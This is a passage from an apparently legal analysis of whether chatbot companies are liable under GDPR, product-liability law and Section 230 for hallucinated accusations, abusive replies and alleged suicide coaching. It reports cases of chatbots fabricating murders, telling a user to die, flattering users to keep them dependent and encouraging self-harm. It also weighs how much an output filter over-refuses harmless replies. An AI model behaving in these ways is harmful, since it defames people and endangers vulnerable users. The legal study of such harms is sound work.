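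OpenAI might also rely on the words "having regard to the purposes". According to Christakis, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office would require more or less accuracy depending on what people use the system for. Users don't expect facts when they ask for a crime story set in Trondheim, but they usually do when they ask who a named person is. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that ChatGPT's only purpose in answering that question was to produce plausible text.

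OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes is a weaker defence under data-protection law than in defamation, where it may affect whether a reader believes the statement. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and makes no exception for companies that warn of errors. A task force of European data-protection authorities said in a preliminary report in May 2024 that such warnings help users avoid misreading the output but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

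### Blocking instead of correcting

An earlier complaint centred on the technical difficulty of correcting one fact. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. OpenAI told him it could not correct the date. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would also suppress everything else about him, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). OpenAI added that blocking all information about a public figure would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to know.

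That last objection is much weaker in Holmen's case. Few people need ChatGPT to tell them about a private individual in Trondheim, so the public would lose very little if his name were blocked. noyb objects that a block hides the false information while the company continues to process it. But if the model holds no separate record of the invented murders, there may be nothing else to remove. Blocking a private person's name seems reasonable, and a company that refuses to do so after a complaint would struggle to defend itself under Article 5(1)(d).

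noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf went further in 2024, arguing that a system that cannot produce accurate results cannot be used to generate data about individuals. The text gives her some support, because the duty to keep data accurate comes before any mention of reasonable steps. But that reading might prevent general-purpose chatbots from discussing real people at all in Europe. Regulators have shown no sign of wanting this, and the phrase "every reasonable step" gives them a way to avoid it.

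By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when someone asked about a person, and it had stopped calling him a murderer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb suspects current models' training data still contain whatever led to the false statement. This is speculation, since nobody has found a source for the story. noyb's stronger argument is that OpenAI uses chats for training by default, so Holmen's own chat could carry the false story into a later model. Web search makes an order to fine-tune the model look less urgent, but it does not undo a past infringement.

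### Can Holmen claim for distress?

In *Österreichische Post*, the CJEU held that a person who seeks compensation under Article 82 must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. But it also held that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. The claimant in that case wanted €1,000 for great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. Distressed users therefore do not need to prove a diagnosis or weeks of disrupted sleep, which makes this rule far more generous to them than the American and English rules on emotional harm.

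In September 2025 the Court applied this to negative feelings. A bank employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to the wrong person, who knew the applicant. Worry, anger and the impression of having lost control over one's data can all count as damage if the claimant proves having felt them, according to heise online's *Job application data breach*. The seriousness of the company's fault does not affect the amount of compensation.

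It is harder to claim compensation for fear of what might happen later. Linklaters' *Allegation of fear does not justify compensation* describes a June 2024 case in which tax advisers posted a couple's tax return to their old address, and nobody could establish how much the new residents had seen. The CJEU held that merely alleging fear is not enough. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), it repeated that a national court must check whether a fear of future misuse is well founded in the circumstances.

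It is doubtful that Holmen's fear of neighbours reading the story meets this test. The new residents in the tax case at least had the envelope in their house, while no one except Holmen is known to have received the story. Independent attempts to reproduce it failed, and ChatGPT no longer produces it. His fear was more reasonable before ChatGPT could search the web, when anyone in Trondheim might have typed in his name and seen the story. His argument would be much stronger if noyb produced the evidence that other accounts had shown the same story.

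He would do better to claim for the shock of reading, falsely, that he had killed his children. That claim would not depend on whether anyone else had read the statement or on what might happen later. Most courts would readily believe that he was distressed, although he would still have to give evidence of it.

*Brillen Rottler* could also help Holmen if his message to OpenAI amounted to a request for correction or erasure. The Court reasoned that a company's refusal of such a request can itself be an infringement, so a person can claim for damage the refusal caused. OpenAI's template answer might therefore support a separate claim. noyb's complaint does not make this argument and relies only on Article 5(1)(d).

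OpenAI could respond that Holmen brought the harm on himself by asking. The claimant in *Brillen Rottler* had signed up for an optician's newsletter, demanded his data 13 days later and then sought €1,000. According to the optician, he did this systematically to obtain compensation. The Court held that a claimant's own conduct can break the causal link if it was the determining cause of the damage. This would weaken the claim of a user who kept prompting a chatbot until it accused them of something, but would hardly affect Holmen's claim, because he asked one ordinary question. It might, however, rule out compensation for any distress that followed from his decision to publicise the story under his own name.

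Any award is likely to be small, because Article 82 compensates rather than punishes. The job applicant won €1,000 at first instance, but an appeal court overturned the award. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes a larger award, to someone whose data the EU's anti-fraud office had unlawfully disclosed. That person proved a withdrawn professorship and effects on their health. The case fell under a different regulation. Holmen could sue in Norway without waiting for a regulator, but the legal costs might well exceed the award.

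### From Norway to Ireland

When a company processes data across Europe, the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally leads the investigation. For OpenAI, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by naming only the American company, OpenAI OpCo. It argued that the Dublin office had no real power over the model, pointing out that LinkedIn listed 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer support.

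This did not work. According to noyb's case log, the Irish commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. The log shows no later step and still listed the case as pending in November 2026. Schrems's complaint had already gone to the Irish commission too. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and the Irish commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists nothing after that.

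The Irish commission's handling of another complaint suggests how these might end. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of any of their data that it had used for training. OpenAI eventually replied that it has no index of its training data by person and that a search for the complainant's email address had found nothing. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. The complainant said they were still dissatisfied but did not reply to the commission's last letter, and the commission treated the matter as settled. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) is dated 9 May 2025, almost two years after the request. A similar settlement might satisfy Holmen, but it would leave the law on hallucinations uncertain.

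Other authorities have commented on inaccurate output more often than they have ruled on it. The Italian authority raised ChatGPT's inaccuracy when it temporarily restricted the service in March 2023. The Hamburg and British positions are guidance. In September 2026 the Irish commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on its supervision of AI. The report's observations on the technology have sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on accuracy.

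The EU is revising the GDPR through the digital omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal merely because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected that change in their October 2026 negotiating position but supported provisions that make it easier to train AI on personal data. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the final text could still differ. Even the Commission's narrower definition would probably have covered the output about Holmen, because it gave his full name and home town.

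## Is a hostile chatbot a defective product?

Vidhay Reddy compared Gemini to an electrical device that starts a fire. Strict product liability has an advantage over most of the claims considered so far, because the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone meant harm or was careless. But American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, and product law mostly compensates bodily injury, which a cruel message seldom causes. A user who was only insulted or frightened will probably get nothing. An EU directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026 will help users with a diagnosed psychological injury.

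### Three kinds of defect

American law distinguishes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.

A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The manufacturer is liable even if it took every possible care. Gemini's message to Reddy may be one, since Google said the message broke the company's policies. Tencent likewise called Yuanbao's insults a low-probability anomaly.

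It is hard to identify the faulty unit. Google's customers share the same models, and nothing suggests that Reddy got a damaged copy. The program picks words at random according to probabilities the model assigns, as its developers intended, and this time it picked hostile ones. A flaw that every copy shares is normally a design defect. Reddy could argue that the unit is the individual reply, because the program generates each one separately and his came out wrong. That is a decent argument, but a court would have to treat a string of words as a product, which American courts generally refuse to do.

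**Failure to warn** covers foreseeable risks that users would not see for themselves. Chatbots carry a notice that they make mistakes, which few people would take as a warning about abuse. It is less clear that a better warning would have prevented the harm. In Florida, the claim fails if the plaintiff never read the label or already knew the risk, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Reddy would have to claim that he would have done his homework without Gemini if Google had warned him that it very occasionally abuses people. Megan Garcia made a similar argument, which is much more credible from a parent choosing an app for a troubled child.

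Warning users that such messages turn up by chance might also help them take the messages less personally, but the Cyberball results suggest that this knowledge would not help much.

### Two tests for a bad design

That leaves **design defect**, the main claim in most of the chatbot lawsuits. States use two tests for it, sometimes together.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Adam Raine's family relies on this test in its case against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

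A jury needs no expert to know that someone asking about retirement income doesn't expect the reply "Please die". But the consumer expectations test protects only expectations of safety. Yuanbao's "get lost" was rude to a customer but put nobody in danger. An unprovoked message urging the reader to die is easier to call unsafe, because some readers will already be thinking about suicide.

Vendors can also argue that language models are too complicated for this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for cases that ordinary users can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes while idling at a traffic light. Users would reply that a driver doesn't need to understand the fuel system to know that the car should not explode. Users have the better argument about the message to Reddy, but their argument is weaker for the slow effects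 of a conversation lasting months, where most people have little idea what to expect.

Another weakness is that users' expectations can fall. As news reports of abusive chatbots accumulate, companies will say that ordinary users now know these programs sometimes behave this way. Accepting that argument would make a product less defective the more often it misbehaved.

Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and considers whether a feasible alternative would have been safer. The plaintiff usually has to present that alternative. California has an unusual rule under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978): once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps the plaintiff a good deal when the company holds all the test results.

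Unprovoked abuse benefits nobody, so the argument would be about the drawbacks of preventing it. Suppose the hypothetical service from earlier, which gives 50 million replies a day, five of them abusive, adds a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. If the program catches nine in ten abusive replies and wrongly stops one in a thousand harmless ones, it would block four or five abusive replies a day and about 50,000 harmless ones. This does little harm if the user only waits a second for a new reply. But if the chatbot refuses to answer, users lose about 50,000 harmless replies a day to spare about five people from abuse, and a company could reasonably call that the worse design. Running the second program on every reply also costs money.

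The plaintiff must also show that the safer design would have prevented this message. Chatbots generate words partly at random, so nobody can prove that for certain, but civil courts require only that it be more likely than not. If a fix reduces the rate of abuse from *p* to *q*, the chance that it would have prevented any given abusive reply is roughly 1 − *q*/*p*. A fix that more than halves the rate therefore meets the standard. When Soligo and colleagues retrained Gemma, the rate fell from 35% to 0.3%, which gives a chance of about 99%.

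Reddy could not use that figure because it measures frustration rather than abuse of users and comes from a different model. But an expert with access to Gemini could run his conversation many thousands of times with and without a proposed fix. Courts have accepted similar reasoning in cases about toxic chemicals, though some judges distrust statistical evidence on its own.

Even if a plaintiff cannot identify the flaw, courts sometimes infer a defect from an accident that ordinarily happens only when something is wrong with the product, as when the steering fails on a new car. A message wishing the user dead in the middle of a homework session looks rather like such an accident. But the plaintiff has to rule out other causes, so Reddy would need evidence that he did not plant hidden instructions. The conversation he shared would help show that.

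Much of this depends on the state. Michigan, where Reddy lives, does not recognise strict product liability, so there he would have to rely on negligence or on an implied warranty, a promise about quality that the law treats as part of a sale.

### What the court decided in *Garcia*

These tests matter only if the chatbot is a product. If it is, a well-developed body of rules applies. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) says some people would call those rules "highly punitive". Courts have typically regarded software as a service, and if the chatbot is one, the user generally has to prove negligence. A Chinese court has treated generative AI as a service.

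*Garcia* is the leading American decision on this question. Judge Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, so the facts that follow are only alleged.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the Character.AI app, then rated for ages 12 and over, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. One asked him to stay faithful to it, and another acted out kissing him. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He quit the school basketball team and spent more time alone in his bedroom. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found the phone some days later and told a character that he could come home to it right now. It urged him to, and moments later he killed himself.

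The characters in the exchanges that Conway quotes never insult or threaten him. They are affectionate throughout.

Florida applies strict liability only to a "product", and the Restatement section it has adopted does not define the word. The section's examples, which include a car, a water heater and a chair, are all tangible. Courts elsewhere had refused to treat ideas as products, even when someone blamed them for a death. They had rejected claims over the literature of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons and over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. The plaintiff, whom a Lyft driver had hit, blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed.

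Garcia objected to the content of the chatbot's messages, which included sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway treated this second set of objections as concerning design choices. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app", so the product claims could proceed on that basis. In the same order she declined, for the time being, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

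Her distinction between design defects and "expressions within the app" is less clear than it sounds. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but every conversation with a chatbot depends on its design. Applied broadly, that reasoning would make any sentence a chatbot writes a product defect, while a broad reading of "expressions within the app" would protect everything it writes.

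An unprovoked insult doesn't fit neatly into either category. The insult is expression, but the model's tendency to produce it comes largely from training, and no author chose the words, whereas the writers of Dungeons & Dragons chose theirs. A user would do best to complain about a missing or broken control, as some Replika reviewers did when typing "stop" failed to end sexual advances. A broken stop command is much like a broken brake, and a court can say so without judging any idea. Reddy's case is harder to frame this way because he was an adult doing homework, so age checks would not have helped him, and he had no earlier abuse to report.

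Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026, and the defendants also agreed to settle four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked* (2026) described the agreements as "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

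Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads it as confirming that courts are extending a design-focused approach from the social-media cases to standalone AI systems. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, is more sceptical, suggesting that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. He has a point, since a single trial judge made the ruling before anyone had produced evidence.

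Since then, a verdict outside the chatbot cases has given plaintiffs some encouragement. On 25 March 2026 a jury found for the plaintiff in a suit that, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, applied product-liability logic to algorithmic design. The law firm calls the verdict a watershed, whatever happens on appeal.

### *Raine*, *Gavalas* and the later suits

Later lawsuits have not settled the question either, and almost none of them concerns hostility.

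Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot coached him. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. These are arguments about causation, and OpenAI could win on them even if ChatGPT is a product.

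*Raine* is now one of twelve cases that a California court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding's official title is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), but the court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product.

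A federal judge in San Francisco has ruled in a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, but only on procedure, so the ruling does not establish that ChatGPT is a product. The case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate blames ChatGPT's design and a failure to warn. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the case because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reported that he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.

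The suit over Jonathan Gavalas's suicide may produce a more useful decision. His family says Gemini's tone changed after he started using Gemini Live, its voice feature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. That allegation ties the harm to a feature and not just to particular sentences, as *Garcia* suggests a plaintiff should.

Google challenged this in May 2026, when it asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the complaint is framed around design but really concerns the chatbot's output, and that such claims have consistently failed (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) summarises the motion). It also argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*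 (2026). If the judge agrees, a plaintiff like Reddy would have almost nothing left to call a defect. No decision on the motion appears to be public.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. It also says that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

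In October 2026, eight state attorneys general and four more private plaintiffs sued OpenAI within a single day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions, and bad medical and tax advice. They also complain of sycophancy, the tendency of some models to flatter and agree, as a way of keeping users dependent, but rudeness to customers is not among the main charges.

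The suit closest to hostility is *Emma v. Google*, which alleges that Gemini persuaded a 13-year-old that she had disorders. False statements about a user's own mind are at least related to defamation and abuse. Emma met the chatbot through Google search on a school laptop and by March 2026 was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, according to the EdTech Law Center, whose lawyers represent her. They plead defective design and failure to warn, and allege that Google's executives knew the model was the company's most dangerous yet. But the case also involves self-harm and a suicide plan, so it will not show how courts treat a case in which the words themselves are the only injury.

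A plaintiff's win in a case about encouragement would only partly help an insulted user. A ruling that a chatbot is a product would apply to both kinds of case, but the arguments about its design would be harder to reuse. Plaintiffs describe sycophancy as something a company chose because it keeps people talking, and they can look for internal documents that show this. No company wants its chatbot to tell students to die, so a plaintiff is unlikely to find documents showing that a company chose that behavior. An insulted user would have an advantage in a risk-utility test, though, because unprovoked abuse has no value to users, while an agreeable manner has real value that a company can cite in its defense.

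### When the user is only upset

Even if a court accepted that a chatbot is a product and that its tendency to abuse people is a defect, most insulted users would still lose, because they have no injury of the kind that product law compensates. The Restatement section that Florida and many other states adopted imposes liability for *physical* harm to the user or the user's property. Plaintiffs generally can't avoid negligence law's limits on claims for purely emotional harm by suing in product liability instead. When customers have sued after finding something revolting in a soft drink, courts have tended to look for physical illness, not just disgust.

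The lawsuits against chatbot companies have mostly avoided this problem because they involved a death. Paul Hebert's case against OpenAI may not avoid it, because he is alive and pleads product liability as well as emotional distress, according to Tech Observer. A ruling that let his product claims proceed without a bodily injury would help someone like Reddy more than another ruling about a suicide. Hebert's case still differs from Reddy's, since he complains of several months' use rather than one message.

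Product liability would need two changes to give abused users in America much protection. An appeal court would have to hold that a model's tendency to produce abuse is part of its design, even though the abuse itself consists of words. Courts or legislatures would also have to accept diagnosed psychiatric injury as harm in its own right. The second change matters more, and it is fairly modest, because requiring a diagnosis would limit the number of claims. Neither change would help Jianghan, who was annoyed for an afternoon by two rude replies from Yuanbao. He would need a law that awarded a fixed sum for each incident, and it is doubtful that replies like those justify such a law.

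### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU has already made both changes, at least on paper. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. It would therefore not have covered Reddy's conversation in November 2024. A chatbot launched before the deadline can still be covered if the company substantially modifies it afterwards, though companies and users will probably disagree about which updates are substantial.

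The directive lists software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, name AI systems and treat software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A chatbot is therefore not merely a service under the directive.

It does not fully settle the argument about words, because another recital says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. The CJEU took the same view under the old rules in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

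A chatbot reply such as "Please die" is probably more than information, although vendors will argue that it is only that. A chatbot is made to produce replies, whereas a newspaper is a sheet of paper that carries somebody's advice. Naming AI systems in the directive would also achieve little if their output were not covered. Another recital states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. However, recitals only guide interpretation, and no court has yet decided the point.

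A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the word "entitled" makes it harder for a company to lower the standard by becoming known for unsafe products. Courts must also consider the needs of the group the product is for, so a companion app for lonely people should face a stricter standard than a coding tool.

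The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, this means damage that a medical professional has certified, that affects the person's general health and that could require treatment.

It also helps claimants get evidence and prove their case. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can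 rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose that in 2027 a homework assistant sends Gemini's message to two students in Vienna who did nothing to provoke it. Anna develops depression, which a psychiatrist diagnoses and attributes to the message. She misses three months of her part-time job and pays for therapy. Bruno has a racing heart, several bad nights and weeks of anger, but never sees a doctor.

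Anna has a serious claim. She can produce the conversation and argue that telling a student to die is an obvious malfunction. She does not have to show that anyone was careless or propose a safer design. The company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which is a defence in most member states. That argument would be weak in 2027, four years after Microsoft described how Bing could go wrong.

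Anna's main problem is proving causation. Once the product counts as defective, the court presumes a causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Nobody has shown that depression typically follows from a single cruel message, and given the current research on psychological harm, it would be hard to show. The rule that eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases suits questions about the model better than questions about Anna's mind. She will probably depend on her psychiatrist's evidence, and the company will ask about earlier episodes of depression and other problems she had that year. If she wins, she can recover the cost of therapy, her lost earnings and, as far as Austrian law allows, damages for her suffering.

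Bruno has no claim under the directive, no matter how defective the chatbot was. He could turn to data-protection law if the message had contained false information about him, but it did not.

Requiring medical evidence draws a rather crude line. Someone with a mild adjustment disorder can sue, but someone who was miserable for weeks and never saw a doctor cannot, so users who want compensation will have good reason to see one. The requirement does at least give companies and courts something they can check.

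The directive does not bind Britain. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 counts impairment of a person's mental condition as injury, which would help Anna. But the Act defines products as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether a chatbot run in the cloud qualifies.

The directive does not cover harm to reputation or dignity. A user in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position could not claim under it for being called a murderer by a chatbot, even if his neighbours believed the accusation. He could claim only if the shock made him ill and a doctor confirmed the illness.

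## Does platform immunity or free-speech law protect the company?

Platform immunity probably does not cover a threat, insult or accusation that a chatbot composes itself, although no American appeal court appears to have ruled on this. Free-speech law helps the company more. If courts treat a chatbot's words like a person's, the law protects merely rude replies but not true threats or defamation. A user who defeats both defences must still prove one of the claims described in the earlier sections.

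### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 is a 1996 federal statute that lets online services carry other people's words without being liable as their publisher. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, courts may not treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any website or app that many people can use. An **information content provider** is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

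If someone writes on Facebook that a neighbour is a thief, the neighbour can sue the writer but not Facebook's owner, Meta. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information provided by "another" content provider. A service that helps to create the harmful words is itself a content provider, and because responsibility "in part" is enough, two parties can be providers of the same sentence. When Google's Gemini told Vidhay Reddy to die, he had been asking it about retirement income, and no one else was in the conversation.

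The statute does not block federal prosecutions or intellectual-property claims. It is also a defence, so the company has to show that it applies.

### Two tests and three kinds of output

Judges mostly rely on two overlapping tests that go back to *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A flat-sharing website required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Fair-housing groups said these questions broke discrimination law. The court refused immunity for the compulsory questions but granted it for a blank box where users could write what they liked.

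Under the **material-contribution test**, a company loses immunity if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a defamatory post does not count, but the court said it would count if a company deleted the word "not" from a user's statement that somebody did not steal some artwork.

The **neutral-tools test** protects a company that supplies a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses but takes no part in the unlawful ones. In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, Goldman complains that the *Roommates* opinion used the phrase "neutral tools" five times without defining it, and that no court has properly defined it since.

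Suppose a job applicant and an employer both ask a chatbot with web search about the applicant, and get the same reply. (Defamation requires that someone other than the person defamed see the statement.) The chatbot finds a blog post saying that the applicant stole from her last employer, and it quotes the paragraph word for word with a link. The blogger made the accusation, the chatbot added nothing to make it false, and finding and quoting pages is a very neutral function. The company is therefore probably immune, and the applicant would have to sue the blogger.

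An appeal court ruling, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), makes that a little less certain. The Third Circuit refused immunity for a recommendation feed that had shown a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge", as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) recounts. But TikTok's feed had picked the video unasked, and the court suggested that the result might be different for a video the child had searched for, which is closer to a chatbot answering a question.

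Now suppose the chatbot summarises a newspaper article instead. The article says the applicant gave evidence at a colleague's theft trial, but the summary says a court convicted her of theft. The model added the conviction, which is the only defamatory part, so this resembles deleting the word "not". In a case about the data company LiveRamp, a court held that the company was the content provider of dossiers on people that it had compiled for sale, because it was at least partly responsible for creating them (extracts in Goldman (2026), *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*). A company whose chatbot adds a false crime to a summary is easier to class as a content provider than LiveRamp was.

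The outcome is less clear if the newspaper got the conviction wrong and the chatbot repeats the error in new words. The material-contribution test favours immunity, because the error came from the newspaper. But if every newly written sentence counts as the company's own content, the company is not immune. Crowell & Moring advise platforms that even a summary of customer reviews may count as new content.

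Finally, the applicant asks for interview tips and the chatbot calls her worthless. The insult doesn't come from a blogger or newspaper, and she supplied nothing unlawful for a neutral tool to process. To claim immunity, the company would have to argue that the insult came from her, or from the millions of people who wrote the training text.

Whether the company is immune can depend on what the user contributed to the conversation. If she types an insult and tells the chatbot to repeat it, the words are hers. If she asks it to make fun of her haircut, she and the company both contribute, which should be enough to defeat immunity, though she would have trouble suing over jokes she asked for. On a site of user-made characters, a persona written by another user is that user's information, but the replies the model composes in character are not, because that user did not write them.

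### The argument over generated text

The simplest argument against immunity is that the model writes the words. The magazine Reason explains that, on this view, the chatbot is the content provider: "It's the speaker." A company could try to argue that its chatbot is therefore "another" provider, separate from itself. But under the statute a provider must be a person or entity, and a chatbot is legally neither.

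Brown Political Review's *Section 230 is Not Fit for AI* reports that Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, have both opposed applying it to chatbots. Their opposition is good publicity for plaintiffs but weak legal authority, because courts interpret the words Congress enacted in 1996 and give little weight to what legislators say decades later.

At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI now generates content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that Section 230 would not protect it (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). His remark is not binding, but he took those four verbs from the statute.

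Those same verbs also support the best textual argument for immunity. The definition of an interactive computer service includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or "reorganize, or translate" it. A translation is entirely new words, and a digest is mostly new words, which suggests that Congress expected some services to write new words without losing protection. But this definition only determines who may invoke the defence, and the information must still come from somebody else. A company can reasonably say that a faithful translation of a libellous article is the newspaper's information, but it can't say the same of a conviction its chatbot made up, because there was no source to translate or digest.

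Companies can also argue that a chatbot produces nothing until a user types something, and that its output depends on what the user typed. This argument has some force when a user has spent an hour coaxing the model into abuse, but very little in Reddy's case, because none of the hostility in the reply came from Reddy's questions.

A company might argue that its model learned every phrase from other people, so its output is their information, rearranged. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* responds that this argument should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. The article also cites Eugene Volokh's reply that people too build their sentences from words they have met before, and they are still liable for libel. Insults need a slightly different answer, because "please die" does exist online. The message to Reddy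 was cruel because the chatbot addressed it to him, which nobody on a forum had done.

The company's most interesting argument is that it isn't "responsible" for the chatbot's message. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit held that a service is responsible for developing offensive content only if it specifically encourages what is offensive about it. Google trains Gemini not to abuse people, so it arguably does the opposite. But Accusearch got its information (other people's phone records) from outside researchers, and the court had to decide whether the company was responsible alongside them. A chatbot's message has no outside author. If Google isn't responsible for it, nobody is, and the statute has no category for information without a provider.

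One policy argument for immunity is that Section 230 lets services end weak lawsuits cheaply, which small developers may need more than Google does. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, an article published by a Harvard law journal, predicted that courts would deny immunity to AI systems that materially contribute to content, and warned that the legal risk would slow the growth of such systems. The data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke instead told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep stretching the statute as far as possible to protect platforms. So far the rulings fit the Harvard article's prediction better.

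### What courts have held

None of the main rulings concerns a chatbot's own reply, so they are useful only by analogy. In each one, a judge had to decide whose words or pictures caused the harm.

The ruling in *Ryan v. X* would protect a company that used AI to block a user's messages, but it does not help a company whose AI wrote the messages. Jeremy Ryan, who sold digital art, sued X after it suspended seven of his accounts, arguing among other things that X had used AI to moderate them. In December 2024 Judge William Orrick replied that no legal authority removed a service's immunity for using a generative model to moderate. Goldman explains in *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* that the content at issue was Ryan's own posts, regardless of who or what decided to remove them.

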